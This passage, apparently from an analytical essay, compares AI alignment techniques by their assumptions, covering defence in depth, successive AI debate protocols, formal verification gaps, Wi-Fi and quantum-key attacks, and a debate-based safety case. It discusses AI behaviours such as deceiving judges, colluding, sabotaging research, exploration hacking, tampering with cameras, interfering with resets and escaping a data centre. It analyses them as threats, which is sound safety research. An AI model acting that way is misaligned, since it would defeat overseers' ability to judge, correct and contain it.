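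All this assumes that the techniques share the assumption, and the experiments give some reason to doubt that. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can adopt different values after *identical* alignment training, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. How training generalizes seems to depend on the details of the method, and each technique needs a different kind of generalization. RLHF needs the model to keep behaving in the ways people rated highly after training ends. Debate needs a model that argues honestly before a judge to be honest elsewhere too. For representation engineering, Dung and Mai worry that training may teach a model to hide deception better instead of giving it up. A model could meet one of these requirements and not another, so doubts about generalization may well reduce some techniques' chances of success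 more than others' and change their ranking after all.

### Which technique makes a good backup?

Developers rarely have to choose a single technique. *Defence in depth* means having several protections, so that a system stays safe when some fail. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares these protections to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard can get through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

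Suppose a company uses B as a backup for A, and the combination works whenever at least one of them does. Its chance of success is

P(A or B works) = P(A works) + P(B works and A fails).

If A works in every case where B does, the last term is zero under any prior, so adding B as a backup doesn't raise the chance of success. In the medical example, A has a 60% chance of success with or without B. Approach D, which trains on medical records, also works in the 30% of cases where the judges are unreliable but trained behaviour carries over, so adding it to A raises the chance of success to 90%.

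The subset claim can therefore rank A at least as high as B only if B never succeeds when A fails, which makes B useless as a backup for A. A backup's own chance of success can be a misleading measure of how much it adds. B succeeds 40% of the time but adds nothing to A, whereas an approach that succeeded 15% of the time, and only when A failed, would add 15 percentage points to the overall chance of success.

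Dung and Mai make a similar case for techniques whose failures are uncorrelated. If ten techniques each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and using ten techniques is no safer than using one. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails independently of the others to one that fails less often but alongside them. This advice applies in many cases where the subset claim doesn't, since two techniques can share most of their failures without either success set containing the other.

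They think combining debate with representation engineering is a large opportunity because it would prevent almost all of their failure modes. According to the marks, at least one of the two techniques withstands deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, extreme capability and difficult checking, and only dangerous generalization defeats both. But each mark covers a single failure mode. If models are deceptive *and* collude, both techniques fail, representation engineering because of the deception and debate because of the collusion.

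If each of the seven conditions had an independent 20% chance of occurring, and a ✗ meant certain failure when that condition occurs, representation engineering would succeed 64% of the time.

| Backup for representation engineering | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training or iterated amplification | 64% |
| Debate | 69–71% |
| Scientist AI | 82–87% |

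The ranges depend on how the question marks are resolved. Scientist AI helps most because no single condition would make both it and representation engineering fail. Without it, no combination of the other six techniques could have more than an 80% chance of success, because that is the chance that alignment training carries over safely.

These figures aren't enough to decide what to build, because a ✗ doesn't mean certain failure and the table leaves out some conditions. They also hold only if one technique can take over when another fails, which may not be possible. Dung and Mai note that it would take substantial research to find out whether Scientist AI is compatible with current methods, although in principle it could act as a guardrail for other AI systems. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, in case a problem such as resistance to shutdown becomes serious. In the medical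 example, unreliable judges might block good answers from D's model. Combining A and D would still protect patients from bad advice, but some would get no answer.

Independence is hard to achieve in practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running 23 models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification. Many of the programs failed in the same places. Across many pairs of models, errors also become more correlated as the models become more capable. Techniques that use one AI to check another, such as RLAIF, may therefore share more failures than a table of conditions suggests. Defences against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, can also fail together because some harmful behaviour is easier to elicit from the underlying model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026),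 this accounted for 71% of the association between the defences' failures.

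## What is lost when a proposal drops an assumption?

Dung and Mai compared existing techniques, but researchers also revise techniques to rely on fewer assumptions. If a revised version did the same job with the same resources and needed only some of the old assumptions, the subset claim would favour it. In practice, dropping an assumption usually changes something else about the technique.

### Bounds instead of an answer

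The econometrician Charles Manski studied this trade-off in statistics. In 2003 he formulated the *law of decreasing credibility*, which is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger. People make strong assumptions anyway, because weak ones often support only a vague conclusion.

Suppose the company in the medical example wants to know how many of 1,000 patients recovered after following the model's advice. It writes to all of them, and 800 reply, of whom 600 have recovered. The company doesn't know whether the 200 who didn't reply have recovered.

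| Assumption about the 200 who didn't reply | Share of all patients who recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 80% |
| They recovered no more often than those who replied | 60% to 75% |
| They recovered exactly as often as those who replied | 75% |

Each assumption implies the one above it, so each conclusion is at least as likely to be true as the one below it, under any prior. But suppose the company will release the model only if at least 70% of patients recovered. Only the last row settles whether that many did. So the company should assume nothing if its only goal is to state something true, but then it can't find out whether to release the model.

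An alignment proposal's guarantee can become vaguer in the same way. To keep it precise, researchers have to replace the dropped assumption with another or accept that the method will need more resources. The theory of AI debate, which they have revised several times since 2018, includes examples of both.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI said the most true and useful things.

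In Irving and colleagues' example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the single line of argument that the debaters chose, not everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

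"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem about an idealized version of debate, in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If both debaters play perfectly, the right answer wins for every problem in the class *PSPACE*. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an impractically long time.

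Counting the primes below a 100-digit number is one such problem. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together determine the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They then divide that half and repeat the process. After about 330 rounds only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

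In a small experiment, the debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of the image. The judge recognized 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The liar couldn't lie about the pixels, and both debaters could search thousands of possible continuations before each move, so the experiment was still close to the idealized case.

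### When neither debater can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described people debating physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error without either debater knowing where it is. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

One illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two primes and is extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. If the debaters keep dividing the range, almost every claim the judge ends up checking will be true.

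With unlimited computing power, the honest debater could solve this by finding the factor. Without it, the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The judge would need about 700 such debates to have an even chance of finding it.

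Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. The corresponding class of problems, MA, is probably much smaller than PSPACE. Dropping the unrealistic assumption of unlimited computing power therefore removed most of the guarantee, even though the protocol stayed the same.

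Debate may still work without the guarantee. Unlimited computing power is one of a set of assumptions that are sufficient together, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Beth Barnes herself suggested in 2025 that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, because they may be hard to construct for an arbitrary claim.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changes the debate protocol to recover a guarantee for an honest debater with limited computing power. The simplest version of the new protocol has three steps.

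1. One debater writes out the entire argument.
2. The other debater either accepts it or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. A liar can no longer hide an error in an unwritten part of the argument. For instance, a liar who claimed that RSA-2048 has no factors would have to write out a check of every candidate factor.

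The new assumption is that the argument has a version that people could check step by step and that is short enough to write out. The count of primes doesn't seem to have such a version. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach a conclusion in only a few steps of its own, while the version people can judge is too long for the AI to produce.

The debaters must also be able to predict how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for people disagreeing, as in their example of a review of research on caffeine and learning. A debater leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

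This version also requires that small errors in such estimates don't add up to a large one. If every estimate is off by at most some amount, the probability of the final conclusion must be off by no more than K times that amount. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repetition can raise that rate. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol still require about 20 million samples of a single disputed judgement, presumably because the proof wasn't designed to keep the number down.

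### Estimating where the flaw might be

Two years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to write everything out. One AI, the *prover*, makes the argument, and the other, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. In the July 2026 version, a debate goes as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
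2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question down into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. If these imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If they imply the opposite, the prover loses points.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with more points at stake each time.
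6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start for agreeing with the estimator's first probability.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the estimate is off by about one percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little.

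Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. The extra power is modest only when each round has few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

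The same defence can defeat a true claim. If an argument needs every subclaim to be true, an estimator can make the conclusion look very unlikely by slightly doubting each one. An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim means an error probability of at most ρε in the conclusion.

For example, suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so an error probability of 25% in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, an error probability of 10% in each is enough, because a different one could be wrong each time, which gives ρ = 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the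 number of rounds. Six rounds would need about 4,000 debates with ρ = 4 and a million with ρ = 10.

Only the honest prover needs the argument to be stable. A dishonest prover still can't gain on average if the argument is unstable, or if it consists of subclaims that neither AI can answer. The conditions for preventing gains from lying are therefore a subset of the conditions for making the right answer win. But this compares two goals for one protocol, much as the table of patients compares a vague conclusion with a sharp one. The weaker goal is also easy to reach in other ways. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a forum summary of the protocol, Barnes points out that one could ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. She had always seen the difficulty as how to accept the honest ones, and she doesn't think the protocol solves her original examples.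 Stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

This protocol's history shows how hard it is to write down a complete list of assumptions. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. It used the probability of each subclaim *given* the others, while the corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then joined as authors. Anyone comparing lists of assumptions before the correction would have seen "stability", but defined in a way that didn't support the theorem.

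The protocol also relies on an assumption that the authors had left unstated. A reader of the forum summary asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Geoffrey Irving replied that the protocol needs some condition like "B knows what A knows", where A is the prover and B the estimator. He thought the authors hadn't said so explicitly because they had worked with the idea for years. The guarantee doesn't apply if the prover is a much stronger model.

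### Is any of these lists contained in another?

The table below lists what each guarantee requires. Dung and Mai's table has a single row for debate, so it can't show these differences.

| | Original debate | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | Decides the last point correctly | Decides one disputed step correctly, or with noise that has a limited effect | Decides the last subclaim correctly |
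| **Honest side** | Has unlimited computing power | Can write out the argument and predict human judgements | Prover can answer its own subclaims; estimator has somewhat more computing power than the prover |
| **Dishonest side** | May have unlimited computing power | May have unlimited computing power | A dishonest prover isn't much stronger than the estimator |
| **Argument** | Can be any size if the debaters can narrow it down to a point the judge can decide | Is short enough to write out | Can be too long to write out, but must be stable |

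None of these lists contains another, as three examples show. A mathematical proof of moderate length in which every step matters suits doubly-efficient debate but not prover-estimator debate. The reverse is true of a conclusion supported by many independent pieces of evidence, each with a very long justification. Only the original theorem covers the count of primes, but its guarantee covers none of the three examples unless the debaters have unlimited computing power.

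If the judge makes no mistakes and we consider only questions whose arguments are short enough to write out, doubly-efficient debate has a guarantee whenever the original protocol does. This is because a debater with unlimited computing power can write out such an argument and predict the judge. Doubly-efficient debate also has a guarantee when computing power is limited. But it loses the questions whose arguments are too long to write out, and that loss wouldn't appear in a list of assumptions about debaters and judges.

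Irving and colleagues compare debate and iterated amplification, another pair whose assumptions are nearly nested. Amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie when a human asks the questions and judges the answers, while debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie when a human judges. Debate therefore doesn't need a human questioner, and it could work even if good questions are too hard for people to think of. But it needs an AI opponent that learns to find the weak points. The simplest forms of amplification use supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, whereas debate depends on competition between the two AIs producing good play. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models under the prover-estimator rules and did not get truthful arguments.

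All three protocols still depend on the judge. When a reader asked about people who rate every negative-sounding claim as improbable, Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and can make the result unsafe before the protocol matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open whether debate can tolerate a judge who answers some questions wrongly.

Researchers sometimes put an assumption back to get a sharper result. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every elementary step of the judge's procedure for deciding the debate, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge reads the pointer and checks that step. If the procedure has a million steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits. This works for essentially every problem that the original theorem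 covers, but it again requires debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves the case of limited computing power as an open problem. The result fits Manski's law, because it is far more precise than what anyone can prove about realistic debaters but depends on an assumption that nobody believes.

### Agreement without a common prior

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a framework that generalizes earlier approaches, including debate, "with fewer assumptions". People and AI systems exchange messages about a task until they agree, meaning that their estimates of how well an outcome meets an objective differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

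The main assumption that Nayebi drops is that the participants start with the same prior. Earlier work relied on it heavily. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with a common prior can't knowingly disagree, and Scott Aaronson showed that two of them need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree approximately, however many states the world could be in. Without a common prior, Nayebi's bound for two agents and one task is on the order of

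D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states of the task. If ε and δ are both 0.1, and we ignore constant factors, the bound with a common prior is 1,000 messages. Without one, it is 10,000 plus D. A task that depends on just 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states. For M tasks and N agents, the bound becomes

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

so doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128.

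Nayebi still assumes that there are finitely many states and that each agent knows which states the others can initially tell apart. The main theorem also assumes that the agents are rational, have unlimited computing power and send messages without noise. When Nayebi relaxes the last two assumptions, agreement remains likely but takes exponentially longer still.

Nayebi's protocol comes close to dropping only one of Aaronson's assumptions, that the agents share a common prior. It eventually leads to agreement with or without a common prior, so it is at least as likely as Aaronson's to do so, whatever probability we assign to the agents sharing one. But suppose the task has a billion states and the agents have time for only a million messages. If they share a prior, Aaronson's bound guarantees agreement in time and Nayebi's doesn't. So when success requires meeting a deadline, Nayebi's result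 may no longer cover every case that Aaronson's does.

Nayebi's approach has a weaker claim to "fewer assumptions" when compared with debate. Nayebi fairly objects that debate needs a correct and unbiased human judge. But Nayebi's main theorem assumes that the agents follow the message protocol and try to agree, while debate protocols are meant to work when one side lies. The goals also differ, because debate aims for a correct answer, and a person and an AI can agree on a wrong one.

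### Will anyone find the approach in time?

In 2021, Paul Christiano described a research method that aims to rely on even fewer assumptions. Most ways of preventing an AI from deceiving people or resisting correction depend on what neural networks learn and how they generalize. Christiano wanted a training algorithm that would work however those facts turn out, and that could compete with unsafe alternatives. He would think of an algorithm, then try to tell a plausible story about how it leads to a deceptive AI. If he found one, he rejected the algorithm, even if he didn't know how likely the story was.

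Training on human feedback failed this test. Suppose an AI predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. An AI that understands the world better than the raters could choose a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras to show false footage that the raters would like. Christiano thought this would probably happen eventually but was far from certain.

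He also tested the stories. One, about a later proposal, involved an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. He realized that this was impossible if the simulation had to include the AI's own computer, but a more complicated version of the story was still possible. If every algorithm he could think of seemed bound to fail, he would consider adding an assumption about the world and discarding the stories that violated it. So even this method may end up relying on an assumption chosen because no algorithm seemed to work without it.

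Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Such an algorithm would look as if it works, but he expected that experiments could still reveal failures nobody had imagined. Until someone finds it, relying on it also means assuming that someone will find it in time. An existing approach doesn't need that assumption, so the unfound algorithm's assumptions aren't a subset of the existing approach's, however few it would need once it existed.

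Suppose such an algorithm would have a 90% chance of working if found, and an existing approach has a 50% chance. With Christiano's estimates, and no allowance for a deadline, the algorithm's overall chance of success is between 22.5% and 45%, below the existing approach's 50%. A deadline could reduce these figures considerably. Researchers took five years to get from a debate theorem for debaters with unlimited computing power to one for an honest debater with limited computing power, and two more to avoid writing out the argument.

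This doesn't mean that nobody should look. If people search for the algorithm and fall back on the existing approach when they don't find it, the overall chance of success is

P(found) × 90% + P(not found) × 50%,

which is between 60% and 70%. The search may take people and money away from the existing approach. At the lower estimate of 25%, it is still worthwhile as long as this doesn't reduce the existing approach's chance of success below about 37%.

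## What new assumptions appear when a proposal is built?

Turning an approach into a working system usually adds assumptions. An *implementation assumption* is one that the working system needs but the abstract proposal doesn't contain. In approach A, judges read every answer before a patient sees it, so the software has to hold back each answer until a judge approves it. If the software releases waiting answers when the queue gets too long, even reliable judges won't protect the patients. Approach B doesn't need to hold answers back, because its model answers patients on its own.

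In the earlier table, A has a 60% chance of success and B has 40%. Suppose the gate has a 50% chance of working, independently of everything else. A's chance then falls to 30%, below B's. For A to keep its lead, the gate's chance of working must be above two thirds. That threshold is only 20% for the pessimist, who gives A 30% and B 6%, but 90% for the optimist, who gives them 90% and 81%.

Each person's threshold equals the probability they give to trained behaviour carrying over if the judges are reliable. The order therefore reverses when A's missing assumption is less likely than the one B adds, which happens most easily for people who have few doubts about B. Several small doubts have the same effect as one large one. Five independent missing assumptions, each 92% likely, reduce A's chance of success to 39.5%.

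Security engineers have spent decades writing down assumptions that attackers then test. Their experience gives some idea of where assumptions tend to be missing.

### Software that comes with a proof

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, with a computer checking every step. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which coordinates several servers that hold copies of the same data. The researchers read the code and documentation to find the developers' assumptions, then ran the programs while deliberately disturbing the network and the file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they found 16 bugs in all.

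| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that reading from the network once returns a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report that any program had passed |
| Specification (the statement of what the program must do) | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
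| The protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. By contrast, a year of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems have many more features and users. But verification seems to have worked where the developers applied it. The bugs were at the edges of the verified code, in components that typically have only a few hundred lines.

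Chapar is a typical case. It implements a published algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so a second copy of an old update could overwrite a newer one. The developers replied that the system stays consistent as long as the network has the properties they had stated. Their proof did show this, but the real network didn't have those properties.

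The 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or misbehave. The other five did neither, but they made the proofs less trustworthy. This difference matters for the subset claim. A program verified with a broken tool runs exactly as well as an identical program that nobody verified. The broken tool can do harm only if it changes what people do, for instance if they trust the proof and test less. So an assumption needed only for the *argument* that an approach works doesn't lower the approach's chance of success in the way that an assumption needed by the *system* does.

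Verification used to take experts years, which limited it to a few important programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with a company called Theorem. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. The proofs cover every input below a certain size, rather than only the inputs a test tries.

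EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits. The proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and programs that do one thing at a time. They assume a fixed amount of memory and rely on models of the Linux operating system and RISC-V processors. Within these limits, the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The libraries may still have other bugs, such as calculating a wrong result without crashing.

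These proofs concern the compiled program that the processor runs, rather than the source code. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this removes the assumptions that the compiler translates the source code correctly and that the researchers' model of the programming language is accurate. Both kinds of proof assume a working processor, but the new ones also depend on a written model of it, which might contain a mistake that a well-tested compiler doesn't. They also don't cover the same library compiled for another kind of processor. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved and what the proof assumes.

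### Wi-Fi and quantum keys

Two proofs about a system can both be correct and still not cover everything its security depends on. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret. Others had proved that the encryption is secure if the device never reuses a *nonce*, a number that should be different for each packet, with the same key.

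The handshake proof didn't cover how often a device may install the key. If the access point gets no reply to its third message, it sends the message again. Many devices then installed the same key a second time and reset the nonce to its starting value. An attacker could cause this by blocking the reply. The device would then encrypt new packets with nonces it had already used, and an attacker who knew the contents of one packet could work out the contents of another. Some Android and Linux devices installed an all-zero key instead, but on most devices the attacker never learned the key, so what the researchers had proved in 2005 was still true.

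Later researchers built a formal model in which an attacker can exploit repeated nonces. The attack appears in the model when there are no countermeasures, and the researchers proved that certain countermeasures are enough to keep the keys secret. Nobody dealt with the assumption for 12 years, until an attack succeeded.

Quantum key distribution (QKD) is closer to the subset claim, because its supporters promote it as needing one fewer assumption. The usual ways of agreeing on a key over a public line assume that some calculation, such as factoring a very large number, is too hard for an eavesdropper. In QKD, the sender encodes the key in single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, which causes errors that the users can notice, however powerful the eavesdropper's computer is.

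But the users' equipment must behave as the proof describes. In 2010 Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues showed that bright light could blind the detectors in two commercial QKD systems, so that they stopped registering single particles and responded only to stronger pulses. An eavesdropper could measure the particles and send the receiver pulses that reproduced the results, without causing the errors that should have revealed the attack. A year later, a team used this method to copy the entire key from a 290-metre link in Singapore.

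QKD's users also have to verify each other's identity, or an eavesdropper could pose as each of them to the other. They can share a secret in advance or use digital signatures, but signatures normally bring back the assumption that certain calculations are hard.

The US National Security Agency has advised against quantum key distribution (QKD) for national security systems, partly because it requires authentication, needs costly special equipment and is difficult to validate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has declined to endorse it for government or military use. In January 2024, the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies wrote that QKD was then suitable only for niche uses. They gave priority to *post-quantum cryptography*, which relies on calculations that experts believe are hard even for quantum computers. All of these agencies were willing to assume that such calculations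 are hard, an assumption QKD was designed to avoid.

Defenders of QKD reply that better designs can deal with faulty detectors. In a version proposed in 2012, only the light sources have to be trustworthy, and the eavesdropper may even control the detectors. In 2022, several groups demonstrated a version that doesn't require users to know how their devices work, although the devices still mustn't leak the key. Defenders also point out that ordinary encryption runs on imperfect hardware too. They add that an eavesdropper can record ordinary encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, whereas an attack on a detector has to take place during the transmission. These are good arguments for QKD in some settings, but its assumptions still aren't a subset of those of post-quantum cryptography, which needs no light source or detector of this kind.

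### From a debate theorem to a deployed model

Alignment proposals have a similar gap between the theorem and the built system, and engineers have far less experience closing it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes what a company would have to show about a model trained with the prover-estimator protocol. A *safety case* is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe where its developers plan to use it.

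In one scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. The model might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another copy works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

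| What the company must show | What this depends on | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to debate almost as well as possible | Ordinary training methods can find such play; the model doesn't hold back during training | Weak for the training methods; no reliable way yet to tell whether a model is holding back |
| A model that debates this well is mostly correct | Obfuscated arguments don't win; arguments are stable; judges make no large systematic errors | A proof for the obfuscated arguments; nothing yet for stability; the judges need much more work |
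| The model stays mostly correct while in use | The company keeps judging the model's work by debate and retraining it | Straightforward if the company sets up the retraining properly |
| The remaining mistakes can't cause a disaster | Sabotage takes many bad actions; separate runs can't build on each other | Needs an analysis of possible attacks |

The debate theorem supports only parts of the first two rows. Even if each of the four assumptions independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only 66%.

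A debater may hold back arguments during training, which is called *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues say there is no way to detect this yet, which they call a major gap. Training reinforces the behavior a model is rewarded for, so a debater that never uses a strong counterargument it knows will not learn to use it, and people may never find out that the counterargument exists. One early idea for detecting exploration hacking is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater still does about as well as before, it probably wasn't holding back.

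In practice, the theorem's assumption about a single judge also splits into two. Human judges are too slow to decide every training debate, so another model imitates them. People must then judge without large systematic errors, and the model must imitate them accurately. The model could misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debater. A prover might also use a term in one sense in one subclaim and in a different sense in another, and judges who see only the last subclaim may not notice. An older form of debate with cross-examination avoids this problem, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

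The last row of the table is more about the data centre than about debate. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake does the greatest possible harm. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and the model makes mistakes in at most 0.1% of them, or ten per run. If successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the company is probably safe. But retraining could make the model capable enough to succeed with five. Mistakes could also add up across runs if the model interferes with the reset, or if copies of the same model coordinate without communicating. And if a single action could cause a disaster, retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues think their argument therefore probably doesn't apply to the most dangerous superhuman systems.

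Some entries in the safety case are claims that the list of entries is complete. The company has to show, with input from experts, that it has found every important way the model could cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues list three: sabotaging the research, sending out malicious code and escaping from the data centre. The company also has to show that there are no other problems with debate as a way of finding the truth. The subset claim's proof requires A's list to be complete, and here that condition is a separate entry with its own evidence. The evidence can be weak, and Buhl and colleagues describe their claim that exploration hacking is the main threat to training as "mostly a hunch". They conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

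*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for coming too late. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life, while writers on alignment tend to present it as a justification for deployment after development. An assumption that is true at launch can become false later. In approach A, for instance, a software update might let urgent answers skip the judges. Buhl and colleagues partly avoid this problem by planning for retraining during use and suggesting regular outside checks that the company follows its own rules.

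### How do people find missing assumptions?

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a method in which a Builder argues that a plan is safe and a Breaker looks for counterexamples. It resembles the method Christiano used to test training algorithms, but Demski also allows arguments that a plan is *probably* safe. The Breaker can show that a stated assumption is implausible, or describe a case in which every stated assumption is true and the plan still fails. Such a case shows that the argument is missing a claim, which the Builder must either derive from the existing assumptions or add as a new assumption.

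For approach A, the Builder might argue that reliable judges let through only good answers, so patients see only good answers. The Breaker replies that the queue could overflow and the software could release answers nobody has read. The Builder now also assumes that the software never does this. The Breaker then suggests that the software might send an approved answer to the wrong patient. Each case may be unlikely, but Demski points out that one counterexample often suggests many similar ones, which together can be too likely to ignore.

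A commenter objected that the exercise leads researchers to treat one speculative danger after another as certain, until they consider only strange and complicated plans. For example, experiments could settle the details that determine whether a trained model learns to manipulate its feedback. Demski answered that the Builder may use such arguments, and wondered whether the bias lay in how he applied the method. The commenter's point is useful for comparing approaches, because a counterexample adds an assumption to a proposal's list, but somebody still has to find out how likely that assumption is to be false.

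Comparing lists of assumptions also creates a bias toward new approaches, because critics have had less time to find the assumptions in them. Debate's list has grown since 2018 partly because researchers kept looking for ways it could fail. Anyone who prefers the approach with the shorter list may be choosing the one that has had less criticism.

Another method is to go through a checklist. Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, published in 2022 by the AI safety company Conjecture, lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing.

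| Assumption | Meaning | Why it may be false for powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The problem has limits that people can estimate | The only known limits on what an AI could do are the laws of physics |
| Direct access | Researchers can experiment on the thing itself | The systems that worry them most don't exist yet |
| Iteration | People can safely fail and try again | The first failure could be a catastrophe |
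| Relaxed ergodicity | Present behaviour is a good guide to the future | An AI that pursues something strongly can make unlikely situations likely |
| Closedness | People can study the thing apart from the rest of the world | An AI could exploit whatever their description leaves out |
| Newtonian reactions | Interventions have direct and predictable effects | An AI may reach the same result by another route |

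Some of these assumptions have become safer to make since then. Researchers now have direct access to models that attack real computer systems and try to hide forbidden actions, as Lindsey reported. Other assumptions can make each other riskier. For example, if nothing limits the harm a failure can do, trying again is no longer safe.

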